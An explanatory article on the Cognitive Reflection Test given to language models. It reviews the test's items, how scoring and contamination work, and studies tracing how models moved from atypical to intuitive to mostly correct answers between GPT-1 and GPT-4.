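# The Cognitive Reflection Test given to language models: how answers changed from GPT-3 to today

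## What is the Cognitive Reflection Test, and how is it given to a language model?

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a set of short problems, each of which suggests a quick answer that is wrong. Psychologists and economists use it to measure how readily people check their first thought before answering. Shane Frederick introduced the test, with three problems, in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). More recently, researchers have given it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, gave the quick wrong answers more often than people do, while ChatGPT, GPT-4 and later models mostly give the right ones.

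### The three original items

In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the respondent has to give the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind at once. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The specific wrong answer that an item suggests is called its intuitive answer, or lure. In problems of this form, where the two prices add up to T and differ by D, the ball's price b satisfies b + (b + D) = T, so b = (T − D)/2. The lure is T − D, which is always twice the correct price.

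In the second item, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the respondent has to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The lure is 100 minutes, which completes a pattern of three equal numbers. The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each machine still makes only one widget, which takes five minutes.

The third item describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, then asks how long it took to cover half. The lure is 24 days, which would be right if the patch grew by the same area each day. Because it doubles daily, it covers half the lake on day 47, one day before it covers the whole lake. On day 24, with 24 doublings left, it covers 1/2²⁴ of the lake, or about one part in 17 million.

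Most new problems written for language models keep one of these structures. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) calls variants of the bat-and-ball problem Type 1, the widget problem Type 2 and the lily-pad problem Type 3. In one Type 3 item, a quantity doubles every day and takes 60 days to reach its full size, so the correct answer for when it reaches half is 59 days and the lure is 30.

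### The dual-process account

Frederick designed the test around a distinction already common in psychology. Some mental processes are fast and effortless, such as recognizing a familiar face, while others are slow and need concentration, such as working out the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. Frederick follows the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West in calling the first kind System 1 and the second kind System 2. No number springs to mind for the square root, hard as it is. A CRT item is easy once somebody explains it, but it is difficult at first because a wrong number comes to mind before the right one.

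In the account behind the test, System 1 first produces a tempting wrong answer. The respondent then either reports that answer or checks it, and a respondent who finds the error uses System 2 to calculate the right answer. Frederick calls the middle step cognitive reflection, the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the response that first comes ...". For the bat and ball problem, Frederick argues that catching the error nearly amounts to solving the problem, because almost everyone who doesn't answer 10 cents gives the correct answer, 5 cents.

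Frederick offers four pieces of evidence that the lures really are intuitive:

- Among all the wrong answers people could give, the three lures dominate.
- People who answered correctly had often considered the lure first. On paper, respondents crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents next to it, but never the reverse.
- Respondents who fell for the lure thought the problem easier than those who solved it did. Those who answered 10 cents estimated that 92 percent of people would get the bat and ball right, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62 percent.
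- People do much better on a problem with the same structure and less convenient numbers. A banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The bagel costs (37 − 13)/2 = 12 cents, and far fewer people miss it.

The last comparison is the most telling because the algebra is identical and the subtraction is harder. The important difference is how easily a wrong answer comes to mind. These results don't show that everyone who answered correctly first thought of the tempting wrong answer and rejected it, and researchers still dispute how much of a person's score reflects checking and how much reflects skill with numbers.

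### Later versions

The original items have become less useful as they have become better known. They also require some arithmetic and are hard enough that in many groups a large share of people score zero. Several teams have therefore written new items.

Good CRT items are hard to write because most people who get one wrong should give the same wrong answer, the lure. Primi, Morsanyi and colleagues (2016), in *The Development and Testing of a New Version*, describe an item that did not work well. It asks how long two people would need to drink a barrel of water together if one could finish it in 6 days and the other in 12. The answer is 4 days, since together they drink 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 of a barrel a day. In an earlier sample, 31 percent of respondents gave the intended lure, but 46 percent gave some other wrong answer. Primi and colleagues dropped the problem from their own six-item test,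 the CRT-Long, which combines Frederick's three items with three others. One of these asks how many students are in a class if one student has both the 15th highest and the 15th lowest mark. The lure is 30, but the correct answer is 29, because 14 students did better and 14 did worse than that student.

Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, tried to remove most of the arithmetic from the test. Their version, the CRT-2, has four questions, one of which asks how many cubic feet of dirt there are in a hole three feet deep, three feet wide and three feet long. The tempting answer is 27, but the correct answer is none, because a hole is empty. Among about 140 students in Los Angeles, numerical skill had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on the original test and 0.31 with scores on the CRT-2. The new questions thus depend less on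 numerical skill, but still depend on it to some extent. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used the CRT-2 because numerical skill varies from country to country.

### When the respondent is a language model

Frederick's respondents saw the problems on a page with a blank after each one and a short instruction to answer as many as they could. A language model receives the problem as text, called the prompt, and continues it. The model divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many layers of artificial neurons process these tokens and compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Hagendorff and colleagues liken a single round of this process to System 1 because it is automatic and runs in only one direction,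 but they do not mean to equate how a model works with human thought.

A model trained only to predict text may follow a question with another question, as in a worksheet, instead of answering it. When Hagendorff and colleagues tested OpenAI's older models, they therefore put the label "Question" before each problem and "Answer" after it, to make an answer the likely continuation. Instruction-tuned models need less of this help because their developers have trained them further to follow requests. In the version that Hagendorff and colleagues describe, people first write sample replies for the model to imitate. Other people then rank the model's own replies, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the first model so that the second model predicts higher rankings for its replies. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

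A model can also use its own output as scratch paper, because each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has written. If a reply to the bat-and-ball problem begins with an equation for the price of the ball, the model predicts the final number from text that includes that equation. These intermediate steps are called written reasoning, or chain of thought. Hagendorff and colleagues encouraged them in one experiment by suggesting that the model use algebra, and suppressed them in another by asking for the shortest possible answer with no explanation.

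Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning before they answer, often by rewarding them for correct solutions to math and programming problems. In many products, the user sees only the final answer or a summary of the steps before it. When a reasoning model replies to a CRT question with only "5 cents", it may have first written several paragraphs of hidden algebra. An older model that replied with only a number had written no steps.

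Another setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If the model assigns each candidate token i a score zᵢ, then at temperature τ the software picks token i with probability exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ), where the sum runs over all candidates. For example, at τ = 1 a model might start its answer with "10" in 60 percent of runs and with "5", the right answer, in 40 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the share of "10" to about 69 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "10" approaches 100 percent, and the results no longer show that the model had a 40 percent chance of answering correctly at τ = 1.

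Hagendorff and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make their results easier to replicate. If a model gave the lure 70 percent of the time at this setting, it gave the lure on 70 out of every 100 different problems, and it would probably give the same answers again. For people, the same figure usually means that 70 out of every 100 respondents gave the lure on the same problem.

Frederick's test leaves a blank for the answer. The closest equivalent for a model is to let it reply freely and have a person read the reply, as Hagendorff and colleagues did. Multiple-choice questions are quicker to score, and *Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT)*, a page in a directory of psychological measures at the University of British Columbia, points to multiple-choice versions for people. But as Primi and colleagues note, a respondent can then pick the correct answer by chance. The options also show the correct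 number to a respondent who might never have produced it, and they limit the mistakes that can appear. A multiple-choice score is therefore not directly comparable with one from free replies.

### Correct, intuitive and atypical answers

The standard CRT score is the number of correct answers. Studies of language models often sort answers into three groups instead: correct, intuitive (matching the lure), and atypical (any other wrong answer). Hagendorff and colleagues also count evasions and failures to understand the question as atypical. GPT-1, a small model from 2018, gave the atypical answer "a lot" to one problem.

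The three-way division comes from research on people. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that a correct answer takes numerical ability as well as the habit of checking, and a count of correct answers mixes the two. Thomson and Oppenheimer explain how the third category helps to separate them. Let C, I and A be the shares of correct, intuitive and atypical answers. The share of answers that avoid the lure is 1 − I, and the share of those that are then correct is C/(C + A). Accuracy is the product of the two:

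C = (1 − I) × C/(C + A)

On this reading the first factor reflects checking and the second reflects calculation.

Suppose two models each solve 10 percent of the problems. The first gives the lure on 85 percent and some other wrong response on 5 percent, and for the second these two figures are reversed. Their accuracy is the same, but the first model makes the mistakes the problems are designed to elicit, while the second model's answers seem to have little to do with the questions. A change from the second pattern to the first would be a substantial change in behavior, even though accuracy would stay the same.

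The extra category for atypical answers is less useful with people, because they rarely give such answers. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Stieger and Reips (2016) found them in 2.3 percent of responses to the bat and ball item, 10 percent to the widgets and 8 percent to the lily pads. A person who gets an item wrong has most likely given the lure, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a language model, especially a small one.

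The formula also transfers imperfectly to language models. In a person, an atypical answer may mean that the respondent rejected the lure and then miscalculated. A model that replies "a lot" has not rejected anything, so a low share of intuitive answers can mean that the model did not understand the questions. Correct answers can also mislead, because Type 2 items already contain the right number of minutes. Hagendorff and colleagues observe that a model can get these items right by repeating the number that occurs most often in the question. Finally, how an answer is classified depends partly on the scorer. For the question about dirt in a hole, Thomson and Oppenheimer counted every number other than zero as intuitive, since people differ in how well they multiply. Their rule would count 9 cubic feet as intuitive, while a stricter rule would count it as atypical.

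### Contamination

Language models learn from very large collections of text, and the presence of test questions or their solutions in that text is called contamination. The original CRT is an obvious candidate. Thomson and Oppenheimer reported that by 2016 more than 1,300 publications had cited Frederick's paper, and that the bat-and-ball problem had appeared in Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in *The New York Times*, and in *Business Insider*. They used the word contamination for human volunteers already knowing the answers. Their own CRT-2 was less familiar to volunteers, but it offers weaker protection against contamination in a language model, because they found its questions by searching the web for brain teasers.

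Hagendorff and colleagues think the three original items and their solutions were probably in the training data of the models they tested. So they used rewritten items, which keep the structure of a published problem but change its objects and numbers. A program generated 50 items of Type 1 and 50 of Type 2, and research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 50 of Type 3.

A model that has memorized "5 cents" can't use that answer when the prices are different. But rewriting the problem does not rule out that the model has seen many similar problems and learned the procedure that solves them. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their Type 1 and Type 2 items in particular are highly schematic. Having the original problem in the training data also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a text that explains the bat-and-ball problem will usually include the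 wrong answer, "10 cents", as well as the correct one, "5 cents".

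## Why did GPT-3 give the intuitive wrong answers?

In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021), Nye, Tessler and colleagues gave GPT-3 the bat-and-ball problem, and it answered 10 cents. They then raised the total price to $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70 while keeping the difference at one dollar. GPT-3 answered 20, 30 and 70 cents, each time subtracting one dollar from the total. The correct answers are 10, 15 and 35 cents. They used "davinci", the largest GPT-3 model then available, at temperature 0.

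Their appendix covers the other two problems, where the results are less regular. In the widget problem, they replaced the repeated 5 with other numbers and kept the 100 machines and 100 widgets. GPT-3 answered correctly for every number from 5 to 10, then gave the lure, 100 minutes, for 11, 12 and 13. The mathematics is the same for all of these numbers. The question has two easy replies, the number repeated in its first half and the 100 repeated in its second, and some superficial difference seems to have determined which one GPT-3 gave.

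GPT-3 received the lily pad problem with eight different durations. It halved four of them (20, 24, 48 and 100 days) and returned no answer for the other four (8, 25, 32 and 36 days). It never gave the correct answer, which is one day less than the full duration.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested GPT-3 on the three original questions among other classic psychology problems. GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three. It answered 100 minutes to the widget question, although Nye and colleagues had received the correct answer, 5 minutes, to the same question. Binz and Schulz wrote "Q:" before the question and may have used a later version of the model, and either difference could have changed the answer.

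Three answers to three famous questions are weak evidence about the cause of the error. Binz and Schulz warn that these problems, or similar ones, may have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 still answered 10 cents when they garbled the question so that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat.

### What changing the wording showed

Two of the three researchers behind the rewritten items described earlier ran a more systematic test. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, used 50 items of each type and a later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained to follow requests. The model gave the lure on 87 percent of the 150 items and the correct answer on 5 percent. Hagendorff and Fabi then took out the words or numbers that they suspected of triggering the error, and the share of correct answers rose to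 95 percent. Their appendix prints one example of each change:

| Type | Original item | Changed item | Lure in the original | Correct answer after the change | Lure given on originals | Correct on changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two appliances cost $200; the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker | The food processor costs $40 | $160 | $160 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 cleaners clean 2 rooms in 2 hours; how long do 5 cleaners need for 5 rooms? | How long do 2 cleaners need for 5 rooms? | 5 hours | 5 hours | 66% | 86% |
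| 3 | Moss doubles daily and covers a rock in 264 days; when did it cover half? | The same question without the doubling | 132 days | 132 days | 94% | 98% |

In every example, the correct answer to the changed item is the lure of the original one. In a Type 1 item with total T and difference D, the correct price is (T − D)/2. Without "more than", D is the price of the other object, and the correct answer becomes T − D. A program that only subtracted the second amount from the first would score 0 percent on the original items and 100 percent on the changed ones, exactly as text-davinci-003 did. These scores therefore don't show that the model could solve the original problems all along and was stopped by a few misleading words.

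So the changed items are easier problems, and the model may have given the same replies to both versions. Removing the doubling from the Type 3 items also leaves it unclear how the moss grows, and 132 days is correct only if the moss covers the same additional area every day. Only the Type 2 scores suggest that the replies changed, because the model gave the lure on just 66 percent of the originals but solved 86 percent of the changed items.

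Psychologists make the same alteration for a different purpose. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, compared the standard bat-and-ball problem with a version that does not tempt people into the error. In this control item, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. PsyPost's *we know when were being lazy thinkers* reports that 98 percent of participants solved the control item and 21 percent solved the standard one. *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of people who had often seen the CRT, calls the corresponding bat-and-ball item the "trivial" variant. The 98 percent is not evidence that people can solve the original problem, and the 100 percent from text-davinci-003 should be read the same way.

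The experiment shows that the words "more than" had no visible effect on the model's answers. To test whether particular words cause the error, a researcher would have to change them without changing the correct answer. For example, the question could give a total of $200, say that the two prices differ by $40, and ask for the lower price, which would still be $80. Hagendorff and Fabi report no test of this kind.

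### Weak arithmetic

Poor arithmetic seems unlikely to explain the intuitive wrong answers. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their 2023 study, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) point out that the lures in Type 1 and Type 3 items also require calculation. To answer $160, a model has to subtract 40 from 200. To answer 132 days, it has to halve 264, while the correct answer, 263, only requires subtracting one. The correct answer to a Type 2 item requires no calculation, since the question already contains it. Poor arithmetic should also produce scattered mistakes, yet all 50 of text-davinci-003's Type 1 answers matched the lure.

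Two other results from Hagendorff and Fabi support the same conclusion. When text-davinci-003 only had to pick the correct number from three options, it still chose the lure on 73 percent of the items. It also fell for 72 percent of their semantic illusions, questions that need no arithmetic but contain an easily overlooked false assumption. One of these asks about Aristotle's allegory of the cave. When the researchers asked separately who wrote the allegory, the model correctly named Plato, and it passed the knowledge checks for all the other illusions too.

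Limited mathematical skill did matter once the model avoided the intuitive wrong answer. When Hagendorff and colleagues told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, it gave the intuitive answer much less often, but 43 percent of its answers were wrong in some other way. Weak algebra therefore helps explain why the model was rarely correct, but not why it gave the intuitive answer so consistently.

### Copying human errors

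GPT-3 learned from text written by people, who often make this mistake, so it may simply have repeated wrong answers from its training data. That could explain the three answers Binz and Schulz received, but not the answer of 70 cents in Nye and colleagues' test or the intuitive wrong answers on 150 items with new objects and numbers. Hagendorff and Fabi accept that models reproduce human biases found in text, but they consider this only a partial explanation because the wrong answers also appear on new items.

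Perhaps GPT-3 instead learned the human tendency to make this kind of error. Hagendorff and Fabi had an item that tests this idea, in which a book and a bag cost $37 together and the bag costs $13 more than the book. Frederick used the same two numbers in a problem about a banana and a bagel, and far fewer people missed it than missed the bat and ball. Text-davinci-003 gave the lure on every Type 1 item, so it must have answered $24 here. People make the error mainly when the wrong number comes to mind easily, but the model also made it with awkward numbers.

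Some of its answers were also plainly impossible. The rice cooker is the cheaper of two appliances that cost $200 together, so it must cost less than $100, but the model answered $160. The lure is impossible whenever the price difference is less than half the total. For a bike and a trampoline that cost $1,000 together and differ by $250, the lure for the cheaper object is $750.

GPT-3 gave the lure more often than people do, but this is weak evidence that it wasn't copying them. At temperature 0, even a model that assigned the lure a probability of only 55 percent would give it every time.

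Correct human writing could have taught GPT-3 the same habit. Schoolbooks contain many exercises that give the total price of two things and the price of one, and pupils correctly subtract to find the price of the other. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes "10 cents" as a fast, high-probability continuation that may come from an implicit norm for simple subtraction problems. On this view, GPT-3 applied the right method for an easy problem to a harder one that looks similar. This explanation fits the awkward numbers better than copied mistakes do, but OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training text, so outside researchers can't check how often either pattern occurs in it.

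GPT-3 models tended to give the intuitive wrong answer even before OpenAI trained them to follow requests. The davinci model that Nye and colleagues used had been trained only to predict text. So had the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, which gave the intuitive wrong answer on 88 percent of Hagendorff and Fabi's Type 1 items. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive biases in general. It measured 32 biases, separated the effects of pretraining, instruction data and chance, and found that the biases originate in pretraining and shift with later training.

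### Answering an easier question

Psychologists usually explain the human error as substitution, in which a person answers an easier question than the one asked. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, uses a question about a park with 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children. If x is the number of children, then 100 + 2x = 140, so x is 20. People are thought to solve 100 + x = 140 instead, which gives 40. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes the same error with a postcard and a pen that together cost 110 cents. People quickly split 110 into 100 and 10 and overlook the words "more than".

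Hagendorff and Fabi propose that language models do something similar, using shortcuts that depend on the form of a question, which they call syntactic heuristics. A total and a second amount lead to subtraction, a run of equal numbers leads to the same number again, and "half of" leads to division by two. This explanation fits the results better than weak arithmetic or copied errors. It predicts the answers of 20, 30 and 70 cents, the $24 for the book, the halved lily-pad times and the unchanged answers after "more than" was removed. It is also compatible with the switch from 10 to 100 minutes in the widget problem, because the form of that question could lead to either answer.

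The explanation also partly restates the results. Saying that GPT-3 answered an easier question means that its reply matched the answer to that question, but doesn't identify which words led to the reply. Tests of newer models on a different task give better evidence that a misleading cue can cause errors. In this task, a person who lives a short distance from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash.

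*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested 14 models on problems of this kind, including 19 scenarios written with strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue. Average accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 percent as the cue weakened, and 12 of the 14 models improved at each step. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) concludes from tests of 12 models that a prominent detail can keep a model from using knowledge it has. Neither study tested GPT-3, but they show that the mechanism Hagendorff and Fabi propose is realistic.

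Semantic illusions involve no subtraction or division, so they need a broader explanation. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that the words in a question make related words more probable in the answer. For example, asking where whales have their gills makes a body part a likely reply. Replies that reject the question are uncommon in ordinary writing, so the model was trained on few of them.

Even for people, psychologists disagree about whether substitution is the right description. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which presents a model of human judgment, treats "10 cents" as the result of a wrong calculation that is very tempting given the numbers. It argues that most people would not otherwise arrive at exactly the same figure. A language model's final answers can't settle this question, because both accounts predict $160 for the rice cooker.

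De Neys and colleagues found that people who gave the wrong bat-and-ball answer were less sure of it than of their answer to the control item, which suggests that they had some sense of a problem. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* proposes a counterpart in a model's probabilities. When two answers compete, the model divides probability between them, and entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures the spread. If "10 cents" has probability 0.6 and "5 cents" has 0.4, the entropy is about 0.97 bits. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, it is about 0.14 bits. At temperature 0 a model replies "10 cents" in both cases, so the early studies, which recorded only the replies, could not detect such a conflict in GPT-3.

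### No space to work before answering

Substitution may explain which wrong answer GPT-3 gave, but not why GPT-3 failed to correct it. A person can think of 10 cents, check it and discard it before answering. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that GPT-3 had no equivalent step, because it could keep intermediate results only in the text it wrote, and its short replies contained none.

In another experiment, Nye and colleagues gave GPT-3 short stories in which people move between rooms and carry objects, then asked where an object was. GPT-3 answered 29 percent of 200 questions correctly. They then used GPT-3 only to translate each sentence into a simple command, such as one for picking up an apple, and had an ordinary program keep track of the people and objects. This combination answered every question correctly. GPT-3 could interpret the individual sentences, but it often failed when it also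 had to combine them.

Lack of space explains the CRT errors less completely. It fits Type 1 items best, because the correct answer takes a subtraction and a division while the lure takes only the subtraction. On Type 2 and Type 3 items, the correct answers take no more steps than the lures. Even on Type 1 items, text-davinci-003 got about 78 percent correct after 30 solved examples, although some of those examples used the same numbers as the item it had to solve. GPT-3's errors probably came more from having no chance to check its first answer than from being unable to calculate the right one.

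A model can still do something like correct itself in a single pass through its layers. *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass* (Hu and Franke, 2024) examined language models on cognitive reflection tasks using the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after a given layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The results suggest that early layers favor the intuitive answer even when the model's final answer is correct.

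Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, followed this up with 18 open models and other kinds of questions. For each layer ℓ they calculated

Δ(ℓ) = log p_ℓ(correct) − log p_ℓ(intuitive),

which is negative wherever the intuitive answer is ahead. One set of questions asked for capitals such as that of Illinois, where Chicago comes to mind more easily than Springfield. On the capitals with a tempting wrong city, the small GPT-2 favored that city throughout. A mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, favored it in the middle layers and the right city in the later ones, and the very large Llama-3.1 405B favored the right city throughout. The pattern was less clear for logical arguments, where tempting wrong answers did not produce larger reversals between layers.

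This method requires access to a model's internal layers, which OpenAI did not give outside users of GPT-3. It is therefore unknown whether the correct answer ever ranked first inside GPT-3 before the model output the lure.

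## How did scores change from GPT-1 to GPT-4?

The main evidence for the change comes from the study that Hagendorff and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in October 2023. They gave the same questions to ten OpenAI models released between 2018 and 2023. The oldest were GPT-1 and GPT-2 XL. Next came four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest: ada, babbage, curie and three successive versions of davinci (001 to 003). The newest were the models behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the researchers call ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

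Each model answered 150 rewritten CRT items and 50 semantic illusions at temperature 0. The researchers allowed 100 tokens per reply, or more where necessary, and cut a reply off once it began to repeat itself or stopped addressing the question. They classified each reply by hand as correct, intuitive or atypical.

For comparison, the researchers recruited 500 people in June 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered one CRT item of each type and one semantic illusion. The researchers excluded the 45 who said they had used a language model or other outside help. The remaining 455 gave about 1,365 CRT answers, or roughly nine per item. They got 38 percent right, close to the 41 percent in Frederick's sample of 3,428, so the new items were about as hard for people as the old ones.

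### From atypical to intuitive to correct answers

Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of intuitive ones. The remaining answers were atypical. The Type 3 figures for babbage and curie follow from their totals.

| Respondent | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | All 150 CRT items | Semantic illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
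| GPT-2 XL | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 34 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 0 / 0 | 44 / 2 | 0 / 12 | 15 / 5 | 2 / 46 |
| GPT-3 curie | 0 / 2 | 42 / 20 | 2 / 42 | 15 / 21 | 4 / 70 |
| GPT-3 davinci-001 | 0 / 68 | 4 / 60 | 6 / 82 | 3 / 70 | 6 / 80 |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | 0 / 100 | 4 / 70 | 4 / 92 | 3 / 87 | 8 / 78 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 0 / 100 | 2 / 56 | 12 / 84 | 5 / 80 | 18 / 72 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 100 / 0 | 24 / 44 | 56 / 0 | 59 / 15 | 74 / 24 |
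| ChatGPT-4 | 100 / 0 | 86 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 88 / 10 |
| People | 35 / 60 | 31 / 63 | 48 / 41 | 38 / 55 | 26 / 64 |

The small models mostly gave atypical answers. In one item, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to work out when the cave was half full. GPT-2 XL's answer was that the colony would take 60 days to double in size, and babbage's was that it would take about 10 days. Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, solved no Type 1 items and 12 percent of the Type 2 items.

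Babbage and curie seem to do better, with 15 percent correct each, but all but one of their correct answers were to Type 2 items. A typical item asks how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. Repeating the most frequent number, here 7, solves such items. Hagendorff and colleagues regard these successes as accidental because both models also tended to repeat the most frequent number in other questions, where it was wrong.

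The three versions of davinci mostly gave intuitive wrong answers rather than atypical ones. They did so on 70, 87 and 80 percent of the items, compared with 55 percent for people, and none of them got more than 5 percent right. Davinci was less accurate than curie, but its answers were much more closely related to the questions, since subtracting one price from another or halving a number of days at least uses the right quantities.

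The pattern changed again with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-3.5 got 59 percent of the items right and gave the intuitive wrong answer on 15 percent, while ChatGPT-4 got 96 percent right and never gave the intuitive wrong answer. Most of their replies also included written reasoning, which the earlier models hardly ever wrote without being asked.

Both parts of the accuracy formula introduced earlier, avoiding the lure and then answering correctly, improved with each model. Davinci-003 avoided the lure on 20 percent of the items and got 25 percent of those right. ChatGPT-3.5 avoided it on 85 percent and got 69 percent of those right, and ChatGPT-4 avoided it on all of them and got 96 percent right. People avoided the lure on only 45 percent of the items but got 84 percent of those right. ChatGPT-3.5 therefore outscored people entirely because it gave the lure less often, since it was wrong more often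 than they were when it avoided the lure.

### Differences between item types

ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 59 percent, but its results differed greatly by item type. It solved every Type 1 item, about half of the Type 3 items and only 24 percent of the Type 2 items. People solved 31 percent of the Type 2 items, and babbage and curie also did better than ChatGPT-3.5 on them, by repeating numbers. ChatGPT-3.5 gave the intuitive wrong answer to 44 percent of Type 2 items and to no items of the other types. The claim in the paper's title that intuitive behavior and reasoning biases "disappeared in ChatGPT" is accurate for ChatGPT-4 on the CRT, but for ChatGPT-3.5 it is accurate only on Type 1 and Type 3 items.

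On Type 3 items, ChatGPT-3.5 got 44 percent of its answers wrong, but never by halving the time. Hagendorff and Fabi found nearly the same pattern in their own test and attribute most of these errors to faulty calculations in the model's written steps.

Davinci-002 and davinci-003 gave the lure on all 50 Type 1 items, and both ChatGPT models solved all 50. A likely reason for this uniformity is that the items are so similar. A program made them by putting different objects and prices into one sentence, and the price difference is always a 1 or a 5, with or without zeros after it. Seven items share a total of $54 and a difference of $50. A model that solves one item will probably solve them all, so the set is closer to a single test than to 50 independent ones.

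If the 150 items were independent, ChatGPT-3.5's score of 59 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The uncertainty about how it would do on other CRT items is greater, because a small change in a template could change 50 answers at once.

The Type 3 items vary more because people wrote them, but some are loosely worded. In one, a heap of leaves doubles in size every week and is 4 meters high after four weeks, and the question is when it was 2 meters high. The expected answer is three weeks. But if "size" means volume and the heap keeps its shape, a heap half as high has an eighth of the volume. The heap was that size three doublings earlier, so the answer is one week.

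*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) turned the 150 items into four-option multiple-choice questions to test a system called Jev, which chose the correct answer 99 percent of the time. Its tables include the 2023 scores for reference only, because those models answered without options to choose from.

### Semantic illusions

The CRT items all require some mathematics and closely resemble one another. Hagendorff and colleagues added 50 semantic illusions, which require no mathematics and are less alike, to see whether the pattern extended further. The standard example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two" and fail to notice that the Ark was Noah's (Beucler, 2025, *Moses illusions, fast and slow*).

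One of the new questions asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". The intuitive answer is Antoni Gaudí, who designed the church, but it is in Barcelona. GPT-1 answered "the church of san francisco" and babbage named the painter Francisco Goya, both atypical answers. ChatGPT-4's answer counts as correct because it named Gaudí and also corrected the city.

Answering "Gaudí" is evidence that a model overlooked the error only if it had the knowledge to notice it. The researchers therefore reset the model after each intuitive answer and asked it about the relevant fact, in this case where the church is. If the model got this wrong, they reclassified its original answer as atypical. The intuitive column in the table includes only answers from models that gave the correct fact when asked directly.

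The check is useful, but some of its follow-up questions are flawed. A model could easily pass a few of them by luck, such as whether Minerva is a Greek or a Roman goddess. Another is meant to test whether a model knows that plants produce oxygen in photosynthesis, but it asks what plants release when they "breathe". Plants also respire, as animals do, which releases carbon dioxide, so a well-informed model could give that answer and fail the check.

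The results resemble those for the CRT, with two differences. Intuitive answers appeared in smaller models, with curie giving them to 70 percent of the illusions but only 21 percent of the CRT items. This makes sense because the intuitive answer to an illusion only requires a plausible continuation of the question, whereas most intuitive CRT answers require a subtraction or division. Accuracy also began to improve slightly earlier. The three davinci versions got 6, 8 and 18 percent right, then ChatGPT-3.5 got 74 percent and ChatGPT-4 got 88 percent, compared with 26 percent for people.

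The 74 percent does not hold for every set of illusions. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested a January 2023 version of ChatGPT on 54 trivia questions that psychologists had used with people. One asks which Charles Schulz comic strip features Snoopy as a black and white cat, although Snoopy is a dog. The researchers told the model to reply "wrong" if it found such an error and gave it an example. It flagged 13 percent of the questions when the false word was close in meaning to the true one ("cat" for "dog") and 17 percent when it was more distant ("mouse"). Vicuna, a small open chatbot, flagged about 2 percent of each.

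Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 13 and 74 percent. Cai and colleagues used different questions and an earlier version of ChatGPT, and required a fixed reply, while Hagendorff and colleagues accepted any answer that pointed out the error. Cai and colleagues also did not check separately whether the model knew the relevant facts, so it may have missed some errors because it didn't know them. Even so, their result makes it doubtful that the first ChatGPT models were generally good at noticing false assumptions.

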